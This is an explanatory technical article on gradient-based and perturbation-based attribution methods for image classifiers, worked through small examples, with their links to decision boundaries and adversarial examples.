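# Attribution methods for deep neural networks and how they relate to decision boundaries

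## Classifiers, decision boundaries and credit

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that measures how much it contributed to that output. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the numbers form a heatmap that a person can lay over the photograph, for instance to check whether a bird classifier responds to the bird or to the branch behind it.

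Attribution methods often produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They trace much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about what a contribution is. One way to define a contribution is in terms of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes, and a growing number of methods compute attributions by searching for this boundary. Finding out how closely these methods agree with other ways of assigning credit takes both mathematical analysis and experiments, and most of the experiments use image classifiers.

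### Scores, margins and boundaries

A classifier takes an input x, a list of feature values, and computes a score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks then apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the prediction.

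Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution as a vector whose entries give each feature's contribution to the output for one chosen class. That output is usually the class score, including in recent work. For example, Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, study methods that divide up the difference between the class scores at the input and at a reference input.

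A classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is that score minus the score of the strongest rival. If a photograph scores 9.1 for beagle, 7.6 for English foxhound and less for everything else, its margin is 1.5. Changing the image may shrink the margin. The decision boundary can be described as the set of inputs where the margin is zero and two classes tie for the highest score. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, instead place a point on the boundary if inputs with different predictions lie arbitrarily close to it. The two descriptions agree except in unusual cases, such as when two scores become equal but neither overtakes the other.

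Some papers, such as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), use "margin" for the distance from an input to the boundary, which is a length in input space. Here the margin is a difference of scores, so an input close to the boundary can still have a large margin if the score function is steep.

### A classifier with two features

A model with two features and two classes might compute a single score, s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and predict class A when it is positive and class B when it is negative. This is equivalent to giving class B a constant score of zero, so the margin for an input in class A is s(x).

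The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, and the weight vector w = (3, 4) is perpendicular to it. Any two points u and v on the line satisfy w·u = w·v = 5, so w·(u − v) = 0. Since u − v runs along the line, w is perpendicular to the line. A vector perpendicular to the boundary is called a boundary normal. With more than two features, the boundary is a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the same argument holds.

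The input (4, 2) has a score of 12 + 8 − 5 = 15. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a step of length one directly opposite w lowers the score by 5, the most any step of that length can. The shortest route to the boundary therefore has length 15/5 = 3 and ends at (2.2, −0.4). In general, the distance is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the full displacement as −s(x)w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

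### Two questions about one decision

Someone who asks for the features behind a decision may want to know what raises the class score or what keeps the input on its side of the boundary. For the model above, the same vector, (3, 4), describes both. It is the gradient of the score at every input, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature, and it is also the boundary normal. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that in this setting the normal is the only vector that faithfully explains the classification. Moving in other directions can also raise the score, but part of that movement is along the boundary and does not affect the margin.

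The agreement concerns sensitivities, but a user may want to know how much each feature contributes to the score. Measured from a baseline (a reference input) of zero, the first feature of (4, 2) contributes 3 × 4 = 12 and the second contributes 4 × 2 = 8, so the first contributes more despite its smaller weight. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a forecast in which capital equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has a much higher return, but with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and the second for 10,000. Contributions also depend on the baseline. Measured from the nearest boundary point instead of zero, the contributions in the two-feature model are 5.4 and 9.6, which add up to the margin of 15, and the second feature contributes more.

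Once each class has its own score, the two questions can have different answers even in a linear model. Suppose the beagle score is 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the foxhound score is 4x₁, where x₁ measures some trait that all hounds share. At the input (1, 2) the scores are 7 and 4. Raising x₁ by one increases the beagle score to 10 and the foxhound score to 8, so the margin falls from 3 to 2. Although x₁ has the largest weight in the beagle score, it is evidence against "beagle rather than foxhound". The boundary normal is the difference between the two weight vectors, (−1, 2). With many classes, each other class has its own difference vector, and the distance to its boundary is the score gap divided by the length of that vector. The nearest boundary may therefore belong to a class other than the runner-up.

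In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) found this pattern in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They assigned credit to "concepts" rather than pixels. Concepts are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity. One concept drawn from beagle images had a strongly negative effect on the beagle-over-foxhound margin. Several others raised both classes' scores, so their effects on the margin partly cancelled out. Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting the two concepts ranked highest for the margin shifted it in the predicted direction more than deleting random concepts did. Ranking concepts by their effect on the margin had the clearest advantage over an ordinary ranking by class importance for concepts that favoured the rival class.

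Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) tested pixel gradients directly in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeating an earlier experiment on nine ImageNet networks. They changed every pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Changing the pixels along the gradient of the correct class's score raised that score, while using the gradient of that score minus the highest competing score raised the class's softmax probability and the networks' accuracy.

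The gradient of a class score can change arbitrarily without moving the decision boundary. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add the same function g(x) to every class score. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The differences between scores don't change either, so the margin and the boundary stay the same. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an altered network that produces a radically different heatmap for the position of a soccer ball but identical softmax outputs.

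That network was built deliberately, and ordinary training seldom produces one like it. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax output, so it does not directly constrain the part that all the class scores share. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that in practice this part reflects what typical images of a class look like, and their experiments on small colour photographs support the idea. They also recommend tracking probability or accuracy when testing an attribution by deleting pixels, since a change in the class score alone may be unrelated to the decision.

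### Networks made of linear pieces

Many deep networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units have positive outputs, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so it is exactly a linear function plus a constant. A part of input space where this holds is called a linear region. The whole network is a continuous function made up of these linear pieces.

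Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a network with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three units. Where x is positive and y exceeds x, the first two units of each layer are on, the third is off, and the output is −x. Elsewhere the output is −y or 0. Even this small network has three, four, five or seven linear regions, depending on which of six published definitions is used. Some count patterns of active units, and others count pieces of the resulting function.

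Inside one region, the two-feature analysis applies unchanged. The difference between two class scores is linear there, its gradient is constant, and the inputs where it equals zero lie on a hyperplane. But this hyperplane may lie outside the region. On the way to it, some units switch on or off, so the formula stops being valid and the predicted tie may never occur. As Wang and colleagues point out, the gradient at the input is then perpendicular to the extension of a boundary piece, while the closest real piece may have a different orientation. The gradient and the boundary normal can therefore point in different directions in a deep network, even with only two classes and one score.

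The edge of a linear region is different from the decision boundary, since the prediction usually stays the same when a unit switches. Inputs tend to be close to such edges. According to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), the average distance from an input to the nearest edge in a freshly initialised network shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units. The number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units, far below the exponential maximum, but a line can still cross many regions in a large network. The small trained networks in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) also have small regions around their training points. A straight path from a photograph to the decision boundary is therefore likely to pass through several regions, each with its own gradient.

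Listing all the regions is impractical in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is also intractable for deep networks, as *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes, so researchers rely on approximations and search algorithms.

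### Adversarial examples

Such searches are best known for producing adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that the model classifies them differently. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. It reports that changes to images of handwritten digits with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

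Geometry accounts for much of the contrast between adversarial changes and random noise. An adversarial example is a point just across the decision boundary, found by following a short route to it. A random step runs mostly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and there are d features, a random step of length L moves only about L/√d towards it. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is about 1/28 of the step's length, so an image can be close to the boundary and still withstand a good deal of random noise.

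The distances involved are small. To change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gives an image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed an average change of only about 0.2% of the image's length as a vector. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli describe adversarial examples as an unsolved problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), and test one network that labels 94.78% of ordinary images correctly but none reliably under attack. They attribute the weakness to the enormous range of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class, which leaves every image near some region of every other class. Other researchers attribute it to the near-linearity of networks or their reliance on predictive but fragile features.

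For attribution, why adversarial examples exist matters less than how they can be used. An adversarial example provides a point on the other side of the decision boundary, a direction from the original input to that point, and an upper limit on the input's distance to the boundary. The limit may be loose, because a search can stop well beyond the nearest crossing. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of their examples fooled networks with other architectures or other training data. Such transferable adversarial examples suggest that different models may share boundaries.

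### Three senses of consistency

Boundary exploration is any procedure that moves an input until the predicted class changes and uses the points reached along the way or at the end. The claim that attribution is consistent with boundary exploration can mean three things.

Procedural consistency means that the attribution and the search for the decision boundary share a computation. For example, Wang and colleagues use a point just across the boundary as the baseline for integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a line from the baseline to the input. Searching for that point is therefore a step in computing the attribution.

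Directional consistency means that the attribution vector points in the same direction in input space as the normal to the decision boundary, or as the displacement that moves the input across the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the plain gradient and the normal of the closest boundary piece, if the gradient changes slowly between the input and that piece.

Feature-set consistency means that the features with the highest attributions are the ones a crossing alters. Whether this holds depends on how the size of a change is measured. In the model with weights 3 and 4, the shortest crossing from (4, 2) lowers the features by 1.8 and 2.4. If only one feature may change, the smallest crossing lowers the second by 3.75. If the goal is to minimize the largest single change, both features fall by about 2.14, so the sizes of the changes no longer rank the features.

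Each of these properties needs its own proof or experiment, because evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) rank the features identically by size but lie more than a right angle apart. The vectors (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are almost parallel but rank the features in opposite orders. A shared computation guarantees neither the same ranking nor a similar direction, since the same gradient of (3, 4) gave contributions of 12 and 8 from one baseline and 5.4 and 9.6 from another.

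## Attribution from gradients

One backward pass computes the whole gradient of a class score by applying the chain rule from the network's output back to its input, so gradients are a starting point for attribution that takes little computation. Since the gradient of a deep network describes only the linear region around one input, many later methods try to include information from outside that region.

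### Saliency maps and saturation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to draw a heatmap, the saliency map. Near a given image the class score S is roughly linear, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. A pixel with a large entry in w needs only a small change to move the score a lot. In a colour image each pixel p has one entry per colour channel c, and the saliency map keeps the largest absolute value:

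M(p) = max over c of |∂S/∂x(p, c)|

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) used saliency maps to locate objects with a network trained only on image labels, not object positions. Simonyan et al. used the maps to start a colour-segmentation algorithm, then drew boxes around the resulting shapes. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions. Large gradients therefore tend to fall on the object, but they locate it only roughly.

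The absolute value hides whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it. A more serious problem is saturation, where a feature matters a great deal but has a gradient near zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, and x is the only feature that could cause this. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a saliency map assigns x zero attribution there.

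*Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes the same effect in an ImageNet classifier that gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the correct class. Multiplying each pixel value by its gradient and adding up the products accounts for only 0.000046 of that. When the image was brightened gradually from black, the probability levelled off at about 20% of full brightness.

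Much of this flatness comes from the softmax. For a class with probability p, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds are close to the margin when one other class holds most of the remaining probability. For the fireboat, p(1 − p) is about 0.000039. After dividing by this factor, the gradient accounts for about 1.2 units of log-odds, while the photograph's log-odds are about 10.2. Explaining a score from before the softmax therefore reduces saturation here but doesn't remove it.

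### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input gives feature i the attribution

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a rate of change into a signed contribution. In a ReLU network, the score within one linear region is w·x + c, where w is the gradient and c collects the effects of the biases. The attributions sum to w·x, so they differ from the score by c.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can badly distort credit because it leaves out the constant term. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this with a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). Just below the threshold, x gets no credit. Just above it, at x = 10 + ε, the output is only ε, but x gets a credit of 10 + ε, offset by −10 for the constant. Saturation also remains a problem, since a zero gradient times the input is still zero.

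In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out two further problems with multiplying the gradient by the input for images. If black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background gets no credit, even when the classifier correctly relies on it. The multiplication also copies the photograph's edges into the heatmap, which can therefore look sharp even when the gradient is not.

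### SmoothGrad

Even without that multiplication, gradient heatmaps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image slightly in a random direction and tracked the partial derivatives with respect to one pixel. The images looked identical and the network classified all of them correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly. This can easily happen in a network with many small linear regions, because the gradient jumps at each boundary between regions.

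They therefore averaged gradients over n noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps on ImageNet photographs, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradients. The comparison was made by eye because nobody knows the correct heatmap.

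Sarpong and Commey identify the limit of SmoothGrad's average as the exact gradient of a different function, the mean of S over Gaussian noise around each input. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed version of the model, whose decision boundary may differ from the original. If absolute values are taken before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any such smoothed model.

SmoothGrad does little against saturation, because the noise may not reach the region where the function still changes. For the function f above, at x = 2 with σ = 0.5, the gradient is 1 only for samples below 1. About 2.3% of samples fall there, so the attribution is about 0.023. A larger σ would reach further, but according to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the noise pushes some pixel values outside their valid range, and these samples add noise of their own to the map. In one of its experiments, as many as 12.62%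 of samples were out of range.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline inside the network. It runs the network on both and records every unit's value. Under its Rescale rule, the backward pass replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio

m = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

and the last step multiplies the result by the feature's own change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, where x′ is the baseline.

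For the function f with baseline 0 and input 2, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The minus signs before the ReLU and before x cancel, so the multiplier for x is also 1/2, and the attribution is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output of f. The rule also removes the jump at the threshold of 10, where the attribution to x from a baseline of 0 is exactly ε.

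The price is that the attribution can depend on how someone has written the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

- f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. In f₁, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1, so the ratio of its output change to its input change is 1/2, and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. In f₂, the outer ratio is 1, but the inner ReLU around x₁ − 1 has a ratio of 2/3, so the attributions are 2 and −1. The chain rule gives both networks the same gradient, but it does not hold for ratios of finite changes.

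Another failure occurs in networks that multiply features together. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at (3, 1). The Rescale rule, with ordinary derivatives for the multiplication, gives each feature a credit of 2, for a total of 4. Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful results on gated recurrent networks, which multiply signals in this way.

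Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network as "relevance". At each unit, it divides the relevance among the units below in proportion to their weighted inputs. The common ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this rule amounts to the chain rule with f(z)/z in place of each unit's slope, where f is the unit's activation function and z is its input. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 or 0, like the slope, so LRP gives the same result as gradient times input. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50 while the slope is only 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed on networks of sigmoid units, concentrating relevance on a few features.

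Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different results for f₁ and f₂. Whether it does depends on how LRP treats constants. If the constants absorb a share of the relevance, as in Ancona and colleagues' proof, LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function, so both networks give 3 and −1. If the inputs receive all the relevance, f₁ gives 1.5 and −0.5 and f₂ gives 2 and −1.

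### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids pixel noise by working with a late layer of a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, A¹, A² and so on, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

αₖ = average over grid positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

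L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM then enlarges L to the size of the image. It works with convolutional networks in general, whereas an earlier method, class activation mapping, needed a particular pooling layer.

Grad-CAM can lose information when it averages gradients over positions. If raising a feature map's value at one position increases the class score and raising it at another decreases the score equally, the map's weight is zero and it drops out of the heatmap, although both positions matter. HiResCAM, a later variant, instead multiplies values and gradients position by position. Grad-CAM's final ReLU also discards evidence against the class. The heatmap can overlap with the pixels that a boundary crossing changes, but it scores regions rather than giving a direction in input space, so we can't measure its angle to the boundary normal.

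### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients (IG) to handle saturation without depending on the network's internal layout. The method averages each partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the feature's change. For a model output F,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturated example, the points on the line from 0 to 2 are 2α, with α going from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 while 2α is below 1 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2, and IG = 2 × 1/2 = 1. IG gives the same attributions, 1.5 and −0.5, for both networks f₁ and f₂.

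The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the property called completeness. To prove it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the IGᵢ on the right. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient jumps, but isolated crossings don't affect the integral, so a separate convention is needed only when the line runs along a kink.

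The same proof works for any smooth path between the same endpoints if we replace (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα with feature i's movement along that path. The attributions therefore have the same total for every path, but how that total is divided among the features depends on the path.

A program approximates the integral by summing gradients at equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is inaccurate. For a ReLU network, a program can also compute the integral exactly, because the network is linear within each of its regions.

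### The axioms

Experiments alone could not settle which method was best, Sundararajan and colleagues argued, because a strange heatmap may come from the model, the attribution method or the altered images in the test. They therefore proposed properties, or axioms, that an attribution should have:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets non-zero credit. A second part requires zero credit for a feature that the function does not depend on.
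- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Completeness.** The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- **Linearity.** The attribution for aF + bG is a times the attribution for F plus b times the attribution for G.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal credit.

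Linearity is useful for studying decision boundaries because a linear method's attribution for the margin equals its attribution for the predicted class minus its attribution for the rival class.

The table compares the methods under these definitions. "Sensitivity" refers to the first part. The first and third rows use signed gradients because absolute values break linearity. Grad-CAM is missing because it scores regions instead of input features.

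| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input (and LRP on ReLU networks, if constants absorb relevance) | no | yes | only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without constants | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes, without products | no | yes, without products | yes | if the network treats both features alike internally |
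| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected Gradients | yes | yes | yes, relative to the average baseline output | yes | if the set of baselines is symmetric too |
| Guided IG | yes | yes | yes | only if the path stays fixed | no |

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise lists SmoothGrad as implementation-invariant and DeepLIFT and LRP as not invariant. Sarpong and Commey's matrix differs in two places. It does not list the plain gradient as satisfying symmetry, although two interchangeable features with equal values must have equal partial derivatives. It also lists Guided IG as satisfying linearity, but that method's path depends on the model, so combining two models can change the path.

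IG satisfies all five axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. But averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. Shapley values are one example, averaging a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

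### Features that equal the baseline

The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula for IG causes baseline blindness. If a pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, the factor is zero, and the pixel gets no credit however large its gradient is. With the usual black baseline, IG gives no credit to any black pixel, so a black ball gets none, as with gradient times input. A curved path can credit such a pixel, but only if the pixel's value moves away from the baseline value and returns to it along the path.

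Sarpong and Commey apply IG to the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each feature 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. The total is 1 in both cases. They regard both results as correct answers to different questions, and see a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as definitive. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a classifier relied on a black object, because a black baseline is a poor way to represent that object's absence.

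Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no visible content. They warn against using an adversarial image, even if its score is near zero, because the attributions could include artefacts of how it was constructed. Methods that place the baseline on or just across the decision boundary deliberately depart from this advice.

### Expected Gradients and Guided IG

Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with many, usually drawn from the training data, and averages the IG attributions:

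EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Here α is uniform between 0 and 1. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the problem of black objects and to tabular data, where zero often has its own meaning. A pixel now automatically gets no credit only if it matches every baseline. The attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. For x₁x₂, giving equal weight to the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) yields attributions of 1/4 and 3/4. The drawback is that credit now depends on a collection of reference images and, in practice, on which of them the program happens to sample.

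Guided IG keeps one baseline but changes the path. Its designers noticed that the straight line often crosses stretches where the output hardly changes but individual gradients are still large, so irrelevant pixels collect credit along the way. Guided IG looks for the path γ that makes this accumulation as small as possible, by minimising

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα| dα

Searching all paths is impossible, so a greedy procedure builds one. Starting from the baseline, it repeatedly finds the features with the smallest absolute partial derivatives, perhaps 10% of them, and moves them to their input values until it reaches the input.

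The endpoints are the same as for IG, so completeness still holds, but symmetry can fail. For x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both partial derivatives start at zero, so the features are tied. If the procedure moves x₁ first, the product stays at zero during that step, and all the attribution goes to x₂. Breaking the tie the other way gives it all to x₁, whereas IG gives each feature 1/2.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, found another source of noise in the individual steps of a path. Each step has a component parallel to the gradient, which changes the output, and a component perpendicular to it, which does not but still shifts credit between features. IDGI drops the perpendicular component. If the output changes by d during a step and the gradient is g, feature i receives gᵢ²d/‖g‖². For the two-feature score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 at (4, 2), starting from zero, this gives 7.2 and 12.8 instead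 of IG's 12 and 8. The ratio is 9 to 16, the same as for IG from the nearest boundary point (5.4 and 9.6), because in both cases the movement that earns credit is perpendicular to the boundary. IDGI preserves completeness but not linearity.

### Where the methods coincide

Many of these differences disappear in linear models. If the score is w·x + b, the plain gradient is w. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, LRP under the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and IG then all give feature i the attribution wᵢxᵢ, as long as DeepLIFT and IG use a baseline of zero. With another baseline x′, those two methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Setting one feature to zero and measuring the drop in the score also gives wᵢxᵢ. Ranking features by wᵢ can still give a different order from ranking them by wᵢxᵢ, as in the earlier two-feature model.

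The agreement extends to ReLU networks without bias terms. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales every unit's value by the same number, so the same units stay active along the line from zero to the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and IG with a zero baseline, which averages the gradient along it, equals gradient times input. LRP and DeepLIFT give the same result.

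With constants or other kinds of units, the methods give different attributions. To measure how much they differ, Ancona and colleagues set random groups of features to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of the group's attributions. They tested networks for handwritten digits, small photographs, ImageNet images and film reviews. DeepLIFT closely matched IG except on the recurrent network, which suggests that it is a good and much faster approximation of IG when the network doesn't multiply features together. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed for almost every group size, so the network behaved almost like a linear model. On the large ImageNet network, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of an attribution wrong.

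They also prove that none of these methods can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model is linear. A single number per feature cannot represent interactions between features.

### The choices behind every method

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy treats such disagreements as the result of five choices, and they argue that no attribution method avoids making at least one of them:

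- The **reference** is the input, or set of inputs, that serves as the baseline.
- The **path** is the route from the reference to the input.
- The **value function** defines what the model outputs when some features are absent.
- The **perturbation distribution** determines which altered inputs count as nearby.
- The **conservation rule** fixes what quantity the backward pass divides among the units, and how.

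Integrated Gradients (IG) depends on a reference and a path. Expected Gradients changes the reference, and Guided IG changes the path. DeepLIFT combines a reference with a conservation rule, while LRP relies mainly on its rule. SmoothGrad similarly depends on the width of its noise. Value functions matter most for methods that remove features, such as Shapley values.

On this view, when two heatmaps differ because they were made with different choices, the difference reflects those choices and not necessarily the model. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers match the choices before comparing methods and report them with every heatmap. Their reporting checklist also includes the exact output being explained, such as a class score or a probability, which the five choices do not specify.

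## Attribution from perturbing the input

Perturbation methods change parts of an input, run the model again and compute attributions from the changes in its output. Most of them don't need gradients, so they work on any classifier. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 such methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which output it tracks, and how it turns the results into an explanation. Removal is the difficult part, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a method can only "remove" a pixel by replacing its value. Replacing enough values can move the input across a decision boundary.

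The earlier two-feature model, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and class A when the score is positive, is small enough to list every case. If "absent" means zero, the input (4, 2) has four versions:

| Features present | Input | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (4, 2) | 15 | A |
| first only | (4, 0) | 7 | A |
| second only | (0, 2) | 3 | A |
| neither | (0, 0) | −5 | B |

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A region counts as absent when the square covers it, and its attribution is the resulting drop in the class score or probability. In the two-feature model, replacing each feature with zero in turn gives drops of 12 and 8, which equal the earlier contributions.

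Occlusion takes one model evaluation per position, plus one for the original image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224 image, this gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions. The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommends 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth results.

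Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable label at each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed the same for most positions, but covering the dog's face changed it to "tennis ball". At those positions, the square moved the image across a decision boundary.

Often no single replacement moves the input across the decision boundary. In the two-feature model, removing either feature leaves the input in class A, and only removing both changes the class. A map of predicted labels would therefore show no effect from either feature. Each removal lowers the score, but the drop alone doesn't show how close the input came to the boundary.

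### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Choose random sets of superpixels to keep, and turn the others grey.
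3. Run the classifier on each altered image z and record the class probability f(z).
4. Give each altered image the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original x and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Select at most K superpixels and fit a linear function g to the results by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ marks each superpixel as present (1) or absent (0).

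The coefficients of g are the attributions. Researchers call g a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier near one input. The method evaluates the classifier once per sample. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on random forests with 5,000 samples, it took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image classifier took about ten minutes.

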